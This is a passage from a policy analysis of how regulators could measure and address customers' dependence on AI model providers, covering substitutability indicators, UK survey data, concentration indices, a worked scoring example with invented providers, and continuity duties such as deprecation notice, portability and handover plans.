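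By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems. Finding alternative suppliers therefore took at most about two months. The agreements don't show how long analysts took to move their work to the new models, or how well the new models did that work.

Some agencies evidently kept using Anthropic's models for much longer. On 24 June, almost four months after the president's instruction, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the National Security Agency had just lost access to the newest model. Reuters reported in *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) that American intelligence agencies had also been working with Anthropic on tests in which Mythos found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems.

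One possible reason is that no other available model was as good at this work. The legal position was also unclear. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation of Anthropic, while an appeals court upheld another, which lets the Defense Department remove the company's products. The case is therefore weak evidence that agencies could not switch, but it shows that a powerful customer with many willing suppliers may take months to stop using one of them.

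### The case that competition protects customers

Much of the evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that customers can choose freely among AI companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in less than a quarter after it launched GPT-5.6 at a much lower price than Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, overtook Fable 5 in business spending within weeks.

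The best model was also less essential than people feared in June. Once Fable 5 was back, most of Anthropic's customers used something else. Willison cites billing data on 70,000 companies from Ramp, which issues company credit cards. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%. Fable 5 came third. If customers willingly use a cheaper model when the best one is available, losing the best one would do most of them little harm.

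New models can also gain customers quickly. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, was among the most-used on Vercel's gateway two weeks after its release. Custody clients, by contrast, can't replace their custodian by downloading an alternative. GLM 5.2's rapid adoption undermines the premise that few providers can offer a comparable model, at least for ordinary work, and gives regulators good reason not to treat every large AI provider as irreplaceable.

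These figures are weaker evidence that customers could switch after a sudden failure. The customers they cover moved one at a time, when it suited them, and many were probably starting new projects or moving between models from the same company. A failure would force all of a provider's customers to move on the same day, including those who had not tested an alternative.

Competition also does little to create spare capacity. Idle servers are expensive, so a company under pressure to cut prices has little reason to keep enough of them to serve a rival's customers. In the long run, rivals would have reason to expand to win those customers, so competition protects users much better when a provider goes bankrupt with months of warning than when it fails suddenly. If rivals were running at 95% of capacity and a provider with 15% of the market suddenly failed, they could take on only about 30%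 of its traffic.

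## How dependence on AI providers could be measured

On 1 December 2026 South African financial regulators published a discussion paper that raises the idea of a category of systemically important AI service providers, modelled on the framework for systemically important financial institutions, according to HeadTopics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*. Regulators would have to decide what to measure before they could put a company in that category. The Basel method starts from market share, but a provider's shares of users, traffic, spending and important work can differ widely, and none of them shows how many customers have a fallback.

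### Indicators from the Financial Stability Board

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board listed indicators that financial authorities could use to monitor dependence on outside AI suppliers. The table shows some of them, grouped under the board's five headings.

| Area | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Third-party relationships | Share of AI applications that outside companies supply; share that run off a firm's premises; share of other bought-in software that relies on AI |
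| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; AI services that banks list in their recovery plans |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers; providers' market shares; exposure to AI services from particular countries |
| Substitutability | Relative cost and performance; cost and time of switching; number of competitors; number of firms using vertically integrated systems |
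| Importance of the customers | Number of systemically important firms that use outside AI for critical operations; share of the sector's assets that such users own |

The last row resembles DORA's test on important banks. Knowing the exposure to particular countries would have been useful in June 2026, when an American order made two models unavailable to customers everywhere.

The board set no weights or thresholds and did not combine the indicators into a score, so two authorities could collect the same data and rank providers differently. It explained that criticality, concentration and a lack of substitutes need not be dangerous on their own, and that the risk comes from how they interact when a service fails. Averages can therefore mislead, because a high value on one indicator can be harmless if the value on another is low.

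Authorities collect little of this data so far, especially on substitutability. Fewer than half of the authorities the FSB surveyed collect monitoring data every year, and none collect it more often. A yearly survey could miss a model that spread as fast as GLM 5.2 did.

The surveys also go to financial firms and generally not to AI providers. A regulator would need reports from both for a full measure. The provider knows how many requests a customer sends but may not know their purpose, and the customer knows what the requests are for but may not know whose computers run the model.

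Another difficulty is that when firms buy a model and adapt it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own.

### What the British surveys found

The best public data come from the joint Bank of England and FCA surveys. The third is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and the fourth, published on 26 October 2026, is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The 2026 figures in the table come from a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), and from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

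| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that third parties supply | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of high-materiality AI systems that third parties supply | – | 35% | 53% |
| Top three model providers' share of the providers that firms named | 18% | 44% | 54% |
| Top three cloud providers' share | – | 73% | 79% |

The figures rise in every row, but the columns are not strictly comparable. The questions and the mix of respondents changed between 2024 and 2026, and most of the detailed 2026 results rest on 105 full responses out of 196, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These results describe only the firms that took part. The 2026 figure in the fourth row covers providers of model APIs, which may be a narrower group than the "model providers" of 2024. The 2022 survey came out shortly before ChatGPT,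 so its 18% figure describes a market in which few financial firms used generative AI.

The fourth row is also easy to misread. In 2024 the survey asked firms for their top three model providers, and the 44% is a share of all the names they gave. Suppose 100 firms all name the same company, and each also names two that no other firm names. That company has 100 of the 300 mentions, or 33%, and the top three together have 34%. The survey would show little concentration even though one company served every firm.

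#### Important systems

Wraight reported that firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024. Multiplying these percentages by the third-party share of highly material systems in each year, which was 53% in 2026, gives the share of all AI systems that were both highly material and third-party. That share fell from about 5.6% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2026.

The percentages fell because firms added many minor systems, so the fall doesn't mean that firms depend less on outsiders. The number of highly material systems grew, so the number of those from third parties must have grown by at least half, though some of the increase may come from the change in respondents. A regulator who tracked only the share of AI systems that are both highly material and from third parties would have concluded that dependence was falling.

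The results also depend heavily on a few firms. The ten firms that reported the most AI systems had 43% of the total, and Lewis Silkin puts the top ten's share of high-materiality systems at 62%. If those ten switched suppliers, the concentration figures for high-materiality systems would change sharply even if no other firm did.

#### Dependence that the survey probably undercounts

Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026, while third parties supplied 39%. At least 17% of all systems were therefore generative AI that firms did not count as third-party. Some of these may run open-weight models on a firm's own computers. But few financial firms train their own generative models, because of the cost and the shortage of skilled staff. The FSB wrote that firms often have to choose between using a pre-trained model and not using generative AI. Many of the generative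 AI systems that firms did not count as third-party would probably stop working if an outside provider's service failed.

Firms also know much less about the AI they buy than the AI they develop. In 2026, 77% reported a deep technical understanding of AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for third-party AI. Most relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. They would struggle to tell a regulator which other companies a supplier depended on.

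The most useful question for measuring substitutability was whether firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud providers. Lewis Silkin reported that firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested such a plan. A regulator could ask the same question about AI models. The answers may get worse. According to HeadTopics' *Bank of England*, a German-language summary of the report by the Bank's AI Consortium, the consortium expects that the ability to replace providers will probably not develop as fast as the use of AI.

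### Users, traffic, spending or critical functions

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was nearly twice its share of tokens, so its measured market share depends heavily on whether a regulator counts spending or tokens.

The simplest measure is the number of users, and Annex XIII of the AI Act already uses the number of registered business users. But counting businesses gives a bank with 200,000 staff the same weight as a café with one employee.

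**Traffic** measures how much work the provider's computers do. It can rise without any increase in dependence. For example, if a company moved its chatbot to a model that reasons step by step, each answer would take more computing power, so traffic would rise even if the chatbot served the same customers. Traffic also doesn't reflect how important a task is, so a request for a joke counts as much as a fraud check of the same length.

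Spending partly reflects how much customers value a model, but it also falls when prices fall. If a provider halved its prices and kept every customer, its share of spending would drop, but its failure would do just as much damage. Spending is also a poor measure of dependence on cheap models, such as the open-weight ones that handle much of the gateway's traffic but bring in little money.

**Critical functions** come closest to showing a regulator what would stop if a provider failed. But firms decide for themselves which functions are critical, and they divide up their work differently. One bank might report fraud screening as a single function, while another reports it as three, for card payments, transfers and cheques. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a member making a similar point at a June meeting about inconsistent definitions of AI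 use cases.

Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing a standard list of functions for each sector and asking how long each one could stop before serious harm began. A function that could stop for a week without serious harm would then count less than one that could stop for only an hour.

A regulator that counts critical functions would still need to measure traffic. Whether rivals have room for a failed provider's customers depends on how much computing power those customers need, which a count of functions doesn't measure. The regulator could use the count to estimate what would stop if a provider failed, and traffic to estimate how much of it could move to rivals.

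### Models bought through a cloud company

The answer also depends on which company a regulator counts as the provider. A bank can buy a developer's model from the developer itself or through a cloud company, and the developer may rent its own computers from a third company. To compare how concentrated a market looks in each case, economists often use the Herfindahl index (also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index or HHI). It is the sum of the squares of all the market shares, in percent:

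**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 on the Herfindahl index, and four companies with 25% of the market each score 4 × 625 = 2,500. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight, so the index rises if the biggest company takes customers from the smallest. The Basel method has the same maximum, but a Basel score describes one bank, while the Herfindahl index describes a whole market.

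Suppose 100 critical functions use models from two developers, X and Y. Forty use X's models bought through cloud company P, and 30 use Y's models bought through cloud company Q. The other 30 use models bought directly from the developers, 20 from X and 10 from Y, but both developers run their own APIs on P's computers.

| What the regulator counts | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| The company on the contract | P 40%, Q 30%, X 20%, Y 10% | 3,000 |
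| The developer of the model | X 60%, Y 40% | 5,200 |
| The owner of the computers | P 70%, Q 30% | 5,800 |

Counting contracts makes the market look much less concentrated than it is. If X withdraws its models, 60 functions lose them, although only 20 contracts name X. The June 2026 order reached customers of cloud resellers in the same way. If P's data centres fail, 70 functions stop. A customer who buys X's model from P and keeps X's own API as a fallback would lose the fallback too.

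A single form could identify a firm's AI providers by asking it to name the developer, the seller and the owner of the computers separately. Many firms could not currently name the owner of the computers. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026) reported in February that it was working with an industry group on operational resilience to make the AI supply chain more transparent, including the hardware, cloud services and models that a system relies on.

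Software a firm buys can also contain a model the firm didn't choose. According to the June minutes, a survey by consortium members suggested that firms rely more on models they reach through online software services than on models they host themselves. These services may be harder to replace, because a customer who can't change the model inside has to replace the whole product.

The published survey figures are too coarse to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the top three model providers have 54% of mentions, they could have 18% each, with many tiny companies sharing the rest, which would put the index just above 3 × 18² = 972. Or one of them could have almost all of the 54%, which would put it near 2,900. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so a market with the same 54% figure could be above or below that threshold.

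### Counterparts for the Basel indicators

Some of the thirteen Basel indicators have natural counterparts in AI, and others apply only loosely. An AI provider's customers are in a similar position to a bank's borrowers, and the cloud companies and chip makers it has promised to pay are in a similar position to the bank's lenders.

| Basel indicator | Possible AI counterpart | Data source | Main flaw |
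|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | Customers' total spending on the provider's models | Provider's accounts | Falls when prices fall, even if nobody leaves |
| Claims abroad | Critical functions of customers outside the provider's home country | Customers' supplier registers | Customers may buy through a local subsidiary |
| Liabilities abroad | Computing power that the provider rents abroad | Provider's contracts | A server's location doesn't reveal which governments can stop the service |
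| Intra-financial system assets | Critical functions that run on the provider's models | Customers' supplier registers | Firms decide what is critical |
| Intra-financial system liabilities | Payments that the provider has promised to cloud companies, chip makers and lenders | Provider's accounts | Private companies publish little |
| Securities outstanding | The provider's bonds and shares | Market data | Misses guarantees from other companies |
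| Assets under custody | Data, customised models and agent settings that only the provider holds | Provider's records | Volume is a poor guide to how hard they are to move |
| Payments activity | Tokens processed in a year | Provider's logs | Treats trivial and vital requests alike |
| Underwritten transactions | New applications that customers launch on the provider's models | Surveys | Many new applications soon close |
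| Trading volume | Requests that arrive through resellers and gateways | Resellers' logs | Counts some traffic twice |
| Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities for trading (three indicators) | Time that another company would need to take over the provider's models | A rehearsal | An estimate is a guess until somebody tries it |

The financial indicators need the least adaptation, but they would miss some important links because AI companies also support one another with guarantees that don't appear as bonds or shares. A company that guarantees a developer's debt can lose money when the developer fails, even if it never lent to the developer. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's backing of other companies in the AI supply chain had raised fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" underlying circular financing.

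The four substitutability rows, by contrast, can be filled with numbers, but like the Basel originals they measure volume, so a regulator would have to guess how hard it would be to switch providers. The analogies to underwriting and trading volume are especially strained. A regulator would do better to drop all four rows and ask customers how many of their critical functions have no tested fallback.

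A count of fallback models would need a strict definition. A fallback should qualify only if the customer has recently run real work through it, because suppliers can change their models at short notice and a replacement that once worked may no longer do so. It should also run on different computers from the main model, or the two could fail together.

None of the counterparts to the banking indicators would measure shared mistakes. The FSB notes that direct measures, such as stress-test results, don't exist yet. Its nearest indicator is the number of institutions that use each pre-trained model. A regulator that tested models for shared mistakes would have to publish the results alongside the score rather than include them in it.

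Regulators would also need to decide whether the total should include functions that don't depend on a provider. Suppose 100 critical functions use AI, 30 of them run open-weight models on the customers' own computers, and the largest provider supplies 35. Its share is 35% of all the functions but 50% of those that have a provider. The first figure is better for judging how much would stop if that provider failed, since the 30 would keep running.

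### A score for four invented providers

Companies A, B, C and D supply the models for 1,000 critical functions. Regulators use the three interconnectedness counterparts from the table and average each company's shares:

| Provider | Critical functions | Promised payments | Bonds and shares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 33% | 36% | 36% | 35% |
| C | 17% | 16% | 12% | 15% |
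| D | 10% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

D is a small specialist whose model screens payments in an unusual format. Few of its customers have found another model that can do this. Of the 1,000 functions, 200 have no tested fallback, and D supplies 90 of those 200.

The regulators give each category half the weight, so A's score is the average of 4,500 and 3,000 basis points, or 3,750. They then consider capping the substitutability score, as Basel does, and setting the cap at 2,000 basis points because there are only four companies.

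| Provider | Interconnectedness | Functions without a tested fallback | Share of those functions | Score | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 60 | 30% | 3,750 | 3,250 |
| B | 35% | 40 | 20% | 2,750 | 2,750 |
| C | 15% | 10 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| D | 5% | 90 | 45% | 2,500 | 1,250 |

The cap halves D's score, moving it from close behind B to just above C, whose customers are much better prepared. The cap therefore obscures the bottleneck that the indicator detected. A loses only 500 points, because most of its score comes from its size and financial links.

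The Basel Committee capped the substitutability category because a few dominant banks gave it too much influence, but that reason would not apply here. In this market, the Herfindahl index is 3,500 for the interconnectedness averages and 3,350 for the functions without a fallback, so the second category is slightly less concentrated. The index also would not help identify D, because it would still be 3,350 if A and D swapped their shares of those functions.

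Averaging is a problem even without the cap. If B fails, 40 functions stop with nothing to replace them, compared with 90 if D fails, yet B has the higher score. Different rules for combining the same two columns would produce different lists:

| Rule | Providers on the list |
|---|---|
| Average of at least 2,000, no cap | A, B, D |
| Average of at least 2,000, with the cap | A, B |
| At least 10% in both categories | A, B |
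| At least 25% in either category | A, B, D |

The third rule, like DORA, requires a supplier to pass every test, so it would exclude D for having too few links, however badly its customers needed it. The last rule would include D without using an average and would be the easiest to explain, but it might also include a company that was the only supplier of something very few people used. Requiring a minimum number of functions would prevent that.

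#### Whether the fallbacks would work

The count of functions without a fallback can understate the danger of a provider's failure because it assumes that every tested fallback would work when needed. It ranks D as more dangerous than A, but A also has 340 functions with a fallback, which would all move to B, C or D at once if A failed. If those providers had room for only half, another 170 functions would stop, bringing the total to 230, compared with 90 if D failed.

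Provider A's failure does less harm than provider D's only if rivals can take on more than 310 of the 340 functions. Each of A's customers could test its own fallback and still not know whether rivals could take on that many, because the answer depends on what all the other customers do. Regulators would need figures for rivals' spare capacity to know whether A or D was the greater danger.

#### Shares and totals

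Suppose D's customers respond to the warning by testing fallbacks for 60 of their 90 functions. The number of functions without a fallback drops from 200 to 140, and D's uncapped score falls from 2,500 to about 1,320. But A now has 60 of the 140, or 43%, so its score rises from 3,750 to about 4,390, although neither A nor its customers have changed anything.

If the customers of each of the four companies instead tested fallbacks for half of the functions that lacked one, the total without a tested fallback would fall from 200 to 100. The danger would halve, but every score would stay the same. Shares can show which provider is hardest to replace, but regulators would also have to publish the total to show whether the problem was getting better.

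## What designation for dependence would require, and its side effects

Once a regulator has ranked AI providers by dependence, it must decide what to require of the highest scorers. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and capability tests suit models that could help somebody build a weapon. Neither does much for thousands of businesses whose work stops when they lose a provider they depend on. A provider with billions in cash can still lose power at its data centre, and a developer can retire a model that has passed every safety test.

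Designation for dependence would require continuity duties to shorten interruptions or help customers get through them. The EU and UK regimes for critical suppliers impose some of these duties, though not yet on any specialist AI developer.

Contracts give customers little protection. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company provides its services "as is" and doesn't promise uninterrupted access. It can end a contract for convenience with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend access if one of its suppliers cuts it off, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. For other claims, its liability is capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute. An insurer that paid $100,000 a year for a claims model and lost $3 million when the service failed could recover $100,000 at most. OpenAI's standard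 agreement of May 2025 had a similar cap, with exceptions such as gross negligence. These terms support one premise of the case for designation, that a provider bears only a small part of the cost of its failure.

### Reporting outages and their causes

Providers already publish some incident reports voluntarily. OpenAI's *gpt-4o-mini high error rate* (2026), a notice about a June fault, records that the affected services had recovered but gives no cause. OpenAI also averages its availability figures across all models, subscription tiers and types of error. If a model with 2% of the traffic failed for a whole day, a traffic-weighted monthly average would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

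A reporting duty could require providers to state the cause of an outage, the supplier where the fault began and the number of critical functions that stopped. Such reports would have shown whether the failure in Memphis caused Claude's outage in September 2026. Regulators could keep security details confidential and still publish how often providers fail because of a shared supplier. Reporting doesn't shorten an outage, but it is probably the cheapest of the continuity duties.

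### Notice before a model changes or disappears

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

Providers can shorten these promised notice periods. An earlier version of the same page, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, set a minimum of six months. The company gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December of that year. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API three months later, and did not explain why it gave less than six months' notice.

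Whether two months is enough depends on how many systems a customer has to test. The insurer in the earlier example needed two weeks of one person's time to check a replacement model for one tool. Checking 20 such tools would take 40 weeks of work, which five people could finish in 60 days or two people in six months.

Customers also need notice of changes to a model that stays on sale. If an update materially reduces what a service can do, OpenAI's agreement requires the company to tell the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A continuity duty would instead require the provider to keep the old version running while customers test the new one. This would leave less room for new models, which Anthropic makes room for by retiring older ones. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring long notice only for models that support many critical functions.

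### Reserved capacity

OpenAI already sells capacity in advance. Its Scale Tier gives a customer a fixed amount of traffic on one version of a model for at least 30 days. OpenAI commits to 99.9% uptime, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes a similar OpenAI product for newer models, available "even during periods of peak demand". In May 2026 the company added Guaranteed Capacity for large customers (Curry, 2026, *OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering*). According to Vaughan (2026) in *OpenAI's Guaranteed Capacity*, customers commit to spending for one to three years, with larger discounts for longer terms, and OpenAI sells the capacity first come, first served until it runs out.

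These products help when demand surges, but not when OpenAI fails. To prepare for a failure, a customer would have to reserve capacity with a rival and pay for it while it sat idle. A reservation of $2 a minute, the amount in OpenAI's example, comes to about $1.05 million a year at list price. Selling capacity first come, first served also means an advertising agency could buy capacity that a hospital would need in an emergency.

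A regulator could instead require providers to serve critical functions first during a shortage. In the earlier example, a provider with 40% of the market failed and its rivals had room for 15 of its 40 points of traffic. A priority rule would decide whose work got that capacity. The duty would fall on the surviving rivals, so designating only the largest provider would put it on the wrong company.

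### Portability and failover tests

Portability means a customer can take what it has built to another provider. Under both companies' terms, customers own what they send to the model and what they get back, but work built with a provider's own tools is harder to move. In June 2026, OpenAI told customers it would close its store of reusable prompts and its agent-building tool at the end of November, and advised them to move the prompts into their own software.

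A fine-tuned model, which a provider adapts with a customer's data, is even harder to move. It runs on the provider's computers, and OpenAI shuts it down along with the base model. If providers had to hand over fine-tuned models, they would give away the parameters of their main product. A more realistic duty would cover the training data, instructions, test cases and agent settings, in a format that rivals can read. The customer would then have to train again elsewhere.

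OpenAI and Anthropic also bar customers from using their models' answers to develop competing AI models. A bank might therefore hesitate to train a fallback on years of its fraud decisions, even though it owns them. A narrow exemption for fallbacks would remove that doubt.

Customers that can switch providers still need to practise doing so. In *Systemically Important Technology*, Werbach and Zaring propose that designated companies run an emergency drill once or twice a year, modelled on the stress tests in which banks calculate how they would fare in a severe recession. An AI drill could be more realistic than a bank's. A bank can't be made insolvent as a test, but an AI provider could refuse requests from an agreed group of critical functions for an hour on a quiet Sunday while the customers' fallbacks took over.

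The drill would also have to include many customers at once. In the four-provider example, only a joint drill could estimate how many of A's 340 functions with fallbacks the rivals could take on together, although the rivals would know the date and might prepare for it.

### A handover if the provider closes

Large American banks must file a living will, a plan for winding themselves up quickly under bankruptcy law without extraordinary government support. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans together. If a bank doesn't correct a poor plan, the agencies can restrict its growth or make it sell parts of its business. Werbach and Zaring want living wills for designated technology companies too.

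Contracts do little to ensure a handover. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, either side could end the contract if the other closed or became insolvent, and the customer's right to use the service then ended immediately. OpenAI's terms for US federal buyers, approved in April 2026, are better because they require the company to keep working during a contract dispute and to refund unused fees if it discontinues a service, though a refund doesn't keep the service running. Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of its retired models and may transfer its contracts to a buyer of the business. Both would make a handover easier, but neither requires anyone to run the models.

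Someone would also have to pay to keep the computers running until customers had moved. In place of bank capital, Werbach and Zaring suggest a "rainy day" fund, which a company could spend on emergencies such as a hack. Paying for a wind-down seems a better use of the money. If a service costs $400 million a month to run and its customers need four months to move, the provider would set aside $1.6 billion. If better portability cut the move to two months, the fund could shrink to $800 million. Unlike the capped substitutability score in banking, this would reward a provider for becoming easier to replace.

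Experience with banks is discouraging, however. Zhang (2026) notes that large financial institutions, their lawyers and regulators spent fifteen years preparing living wills and a special procedure for liquidating giant firms. Yet nobody seems to have used either in the panic of March 2023, which began with a run on Silicon Valley Bank. An AI provider would probably run out of money more slowly than a bank in a run, which would leave more time to use a plan, but a plan that nobody has rehearsed is unlikely to work at short notice.

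### Designating a model, a service or a company

The EU AI Act applies systemic-risk status to individual models, whereas the Basel Committee scores a whole banking group, including its subsidiaries.

Models are replaced too quickly for regulators to designate them individually for dependence. OpenAI will have sold GPT-5 through its API for 16 months when it retires the model on 11 December 2026, and a British designation takes about six months. Regulators would often finish designating a model just as customers were moving to the same provider's next one.

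A whole company can be too broad a unit to designate. Werbach and Zaring note that Amazon's cloud business may be more systemically important than its online shop, and that regulators would have to decide whether to measure the whole company or its parts. The choice matters less for a specialist such as Anthropic, because most of what it sells is access to its models.

Designating the service, such as an API or a cloud company's model platform, would fit the dependence data best. Supplier registers record which services a firm buys and which functions they support, and a service continues when one model replaces another. Designating the service would also settle which company has to warn customers that a model is being retired, which designating the model would not. Anthropic sets retirement dates for Claude on its own API and on the cloud platforms that it operates, but Amazon sets its own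 dates for Claude on Bedrock, its model platform. Google's cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, so two customers of the same cloud could lose the same model on different days.

Some duties still have to reach beyond the company that operates the service:

| Duty | Who would have to carry it out |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | The operator of the service, with information from its suppliers |
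| Notice of retirement | The developer, and any reseller that sets its own dates |
| Priority for critical functions | The operator and its rivals |
| Portability | Whichever company stores the customer's work |
| Failover tests | The operator, the customers and the fallback providers |
| Handover plan | The parent company, since a service can't go bankrupt by itself |

A regulator could therefore select services first and then designate the companies that provide them. Similarly, in Britain the Treasury designates a company, while the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee only its material services. The regulator would have to count services that run on the same models together, or a provider could stay below the threshold by dividing one service into several.

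### Whether designation implies a rescue

The Basel Committee warns that when people expect a government to save an important bank, lenders stop watching it closely, it takes more risks, and rivals without the same backing are at a disadvantage. If a designated AI company owed $50 billion and lenders accepted an interest rate half a percentage point lower because they expected a rescue, the company would save $250 million a year, while taxpayers would carry a risk that nobody had voted for.

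People already wonder whether the government would rescue AI developers, even without any designation. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, appeared to suggest a federal backstop in November 2025, a remark that Axios (2025) called misunderstood. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, but argues that developers still gain from seeming too big to fail. In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the industry was becoming too big to fail, according to Stanciuc (2026).

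An official list would add to expectations of a rescue, but probably by less than it would for an obscure company. Leaving a company off a list doesn't prevent a rescue. Silicon Valley Bank was not a G-SIB, yet the American authorities protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit.

Some politicians want to rule out rescues in advance. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that investors may be assuming they will get a bailout as in 2008, and that Congress should make clear they won't get one. House Democrats have drafted a resolution with the same aim, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Such promises are hard to keep if hospitals and payment systems are about to lose a service. A funded handover plan would make refusing a rescue more credible, because the service could continue while shareholders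 and lenders took the losses.

Rescuing an AI provider would also work differently from rescuing a bank. Guaranteeing deposits can stop a run quickly, sometimes without the government paying out much, because depositors no longer have a reason to withdraw. An AI provider that can't cover its running costs would need money every month until it became profitable or its customers left.

### Whether the duties would protect the largest providers

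Large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones. *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative site RedState, objects to federal safety rules on the grounds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford many lawyers and compliance officers, but a start-up challenging them can't. If continuity duties cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a provider that earns $20 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million.

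The objection is weaker against designation for dependence, because the duties would apply only to providers above a threshold. A start-up with few customers would be exempt, and the burden would give large providers a small reason not to grow, as the Basel Committee intends for banks. Portability would also help newcomers by making customers easier to win.

Three effects could still favour the incumbents. Banks might treat designation as a mark of quality and prefer designated suppliers. A small bottleneck, such as company D in the example with four providers, would face nearly the same fixed costs as a much larger provider. Reserved capacity could tie customers to one provider for years, and OpenAI's discounts for three-year commitments already encourage this. Werbach and Zaring also expect designated companies to pass the costs of resilience on to their clients, so customers would pay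 for their own protection, though the paper presents this as reassurance for the companies.

Research on the economics of AI supply chains gives only indirect help. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) modelled a market in which two competing firms fine-tune one provider's foundation model and sell it to consumers. In the model, policies that made the firms compete harder on quality always benefited consumers, but they raised the provider's profits and cut the firms' profits. Policies that promoted price competition could raise the firms' profits and cut the provider's. Because lower prices gave the firms less reason to invest in fine-tuning, these policies benefited consumers only when computing or data preparation was expensive.

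A rule that made applications publish how reliable they are might act like a push to compete on quality. If so, firms would spend more on the provider's services, and some of the benefit would go to the provider the rule was meant to restrain. But the model has only one provider, with no entry or switching, so it can't show whether designation would entrench the largest providers. It shows only that a rule for one layer of the supply chain can move profits to another.

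### Keeping a service running and switching a model off

A regulator worried about dependence wants a model to stay available, while one worried about dangerous capabilities may want to withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power governments should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

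Existing contracts let both companies suspend a service when the law requires it, and let OpenAI do so without warning in a security emergency. A duty to keep services running would be dangerous if it overrode legal orders to suspend them, but regulators are unlikely to write one that does. The more realistic worry is that a government will hesitate to shut down a model that too many people need. Some federal agencies were slow to stop using Anthropic even after the president told them to. Withdrawing Fable 5 in June 2026 was easier, because few customers could have come to depend on it in three days.

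The two aims conflict less if the duty applies to the service rather than the model. After a safety order, the provider would have to offer customers an older, safer model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 in June. The provider would need enough computing power to keep that model ready. If the older model has the same fault, or the order covers everything the provider sells, customers would need a tested fallback from another company.

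Banking offers less guidance on what to do when a regulator suspends an AI model for safety reasons. Supervisors can close a bank on a Friday and move its deposits to another bank by Monday, because customers need their money and not that particular bank. If the model itself is dangerous, handing it to another company transfers the danger too. A handover plan can therefore keep the service running after a provider's bankruptcy, but not during a safety suspension.

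The relevant information may also be split between authorities. In the EU, the Commission oversees the most capable models and the ESAs oversee critical suppliers to finance. The Commission could restrict a model without knowing which payment systems rely on it, unless it had to consult the ESAs first. In an emergency, that consultation would have to finish within hours, so the ESAs would need to keep an up-to-date record of critical functions and fallbacks.
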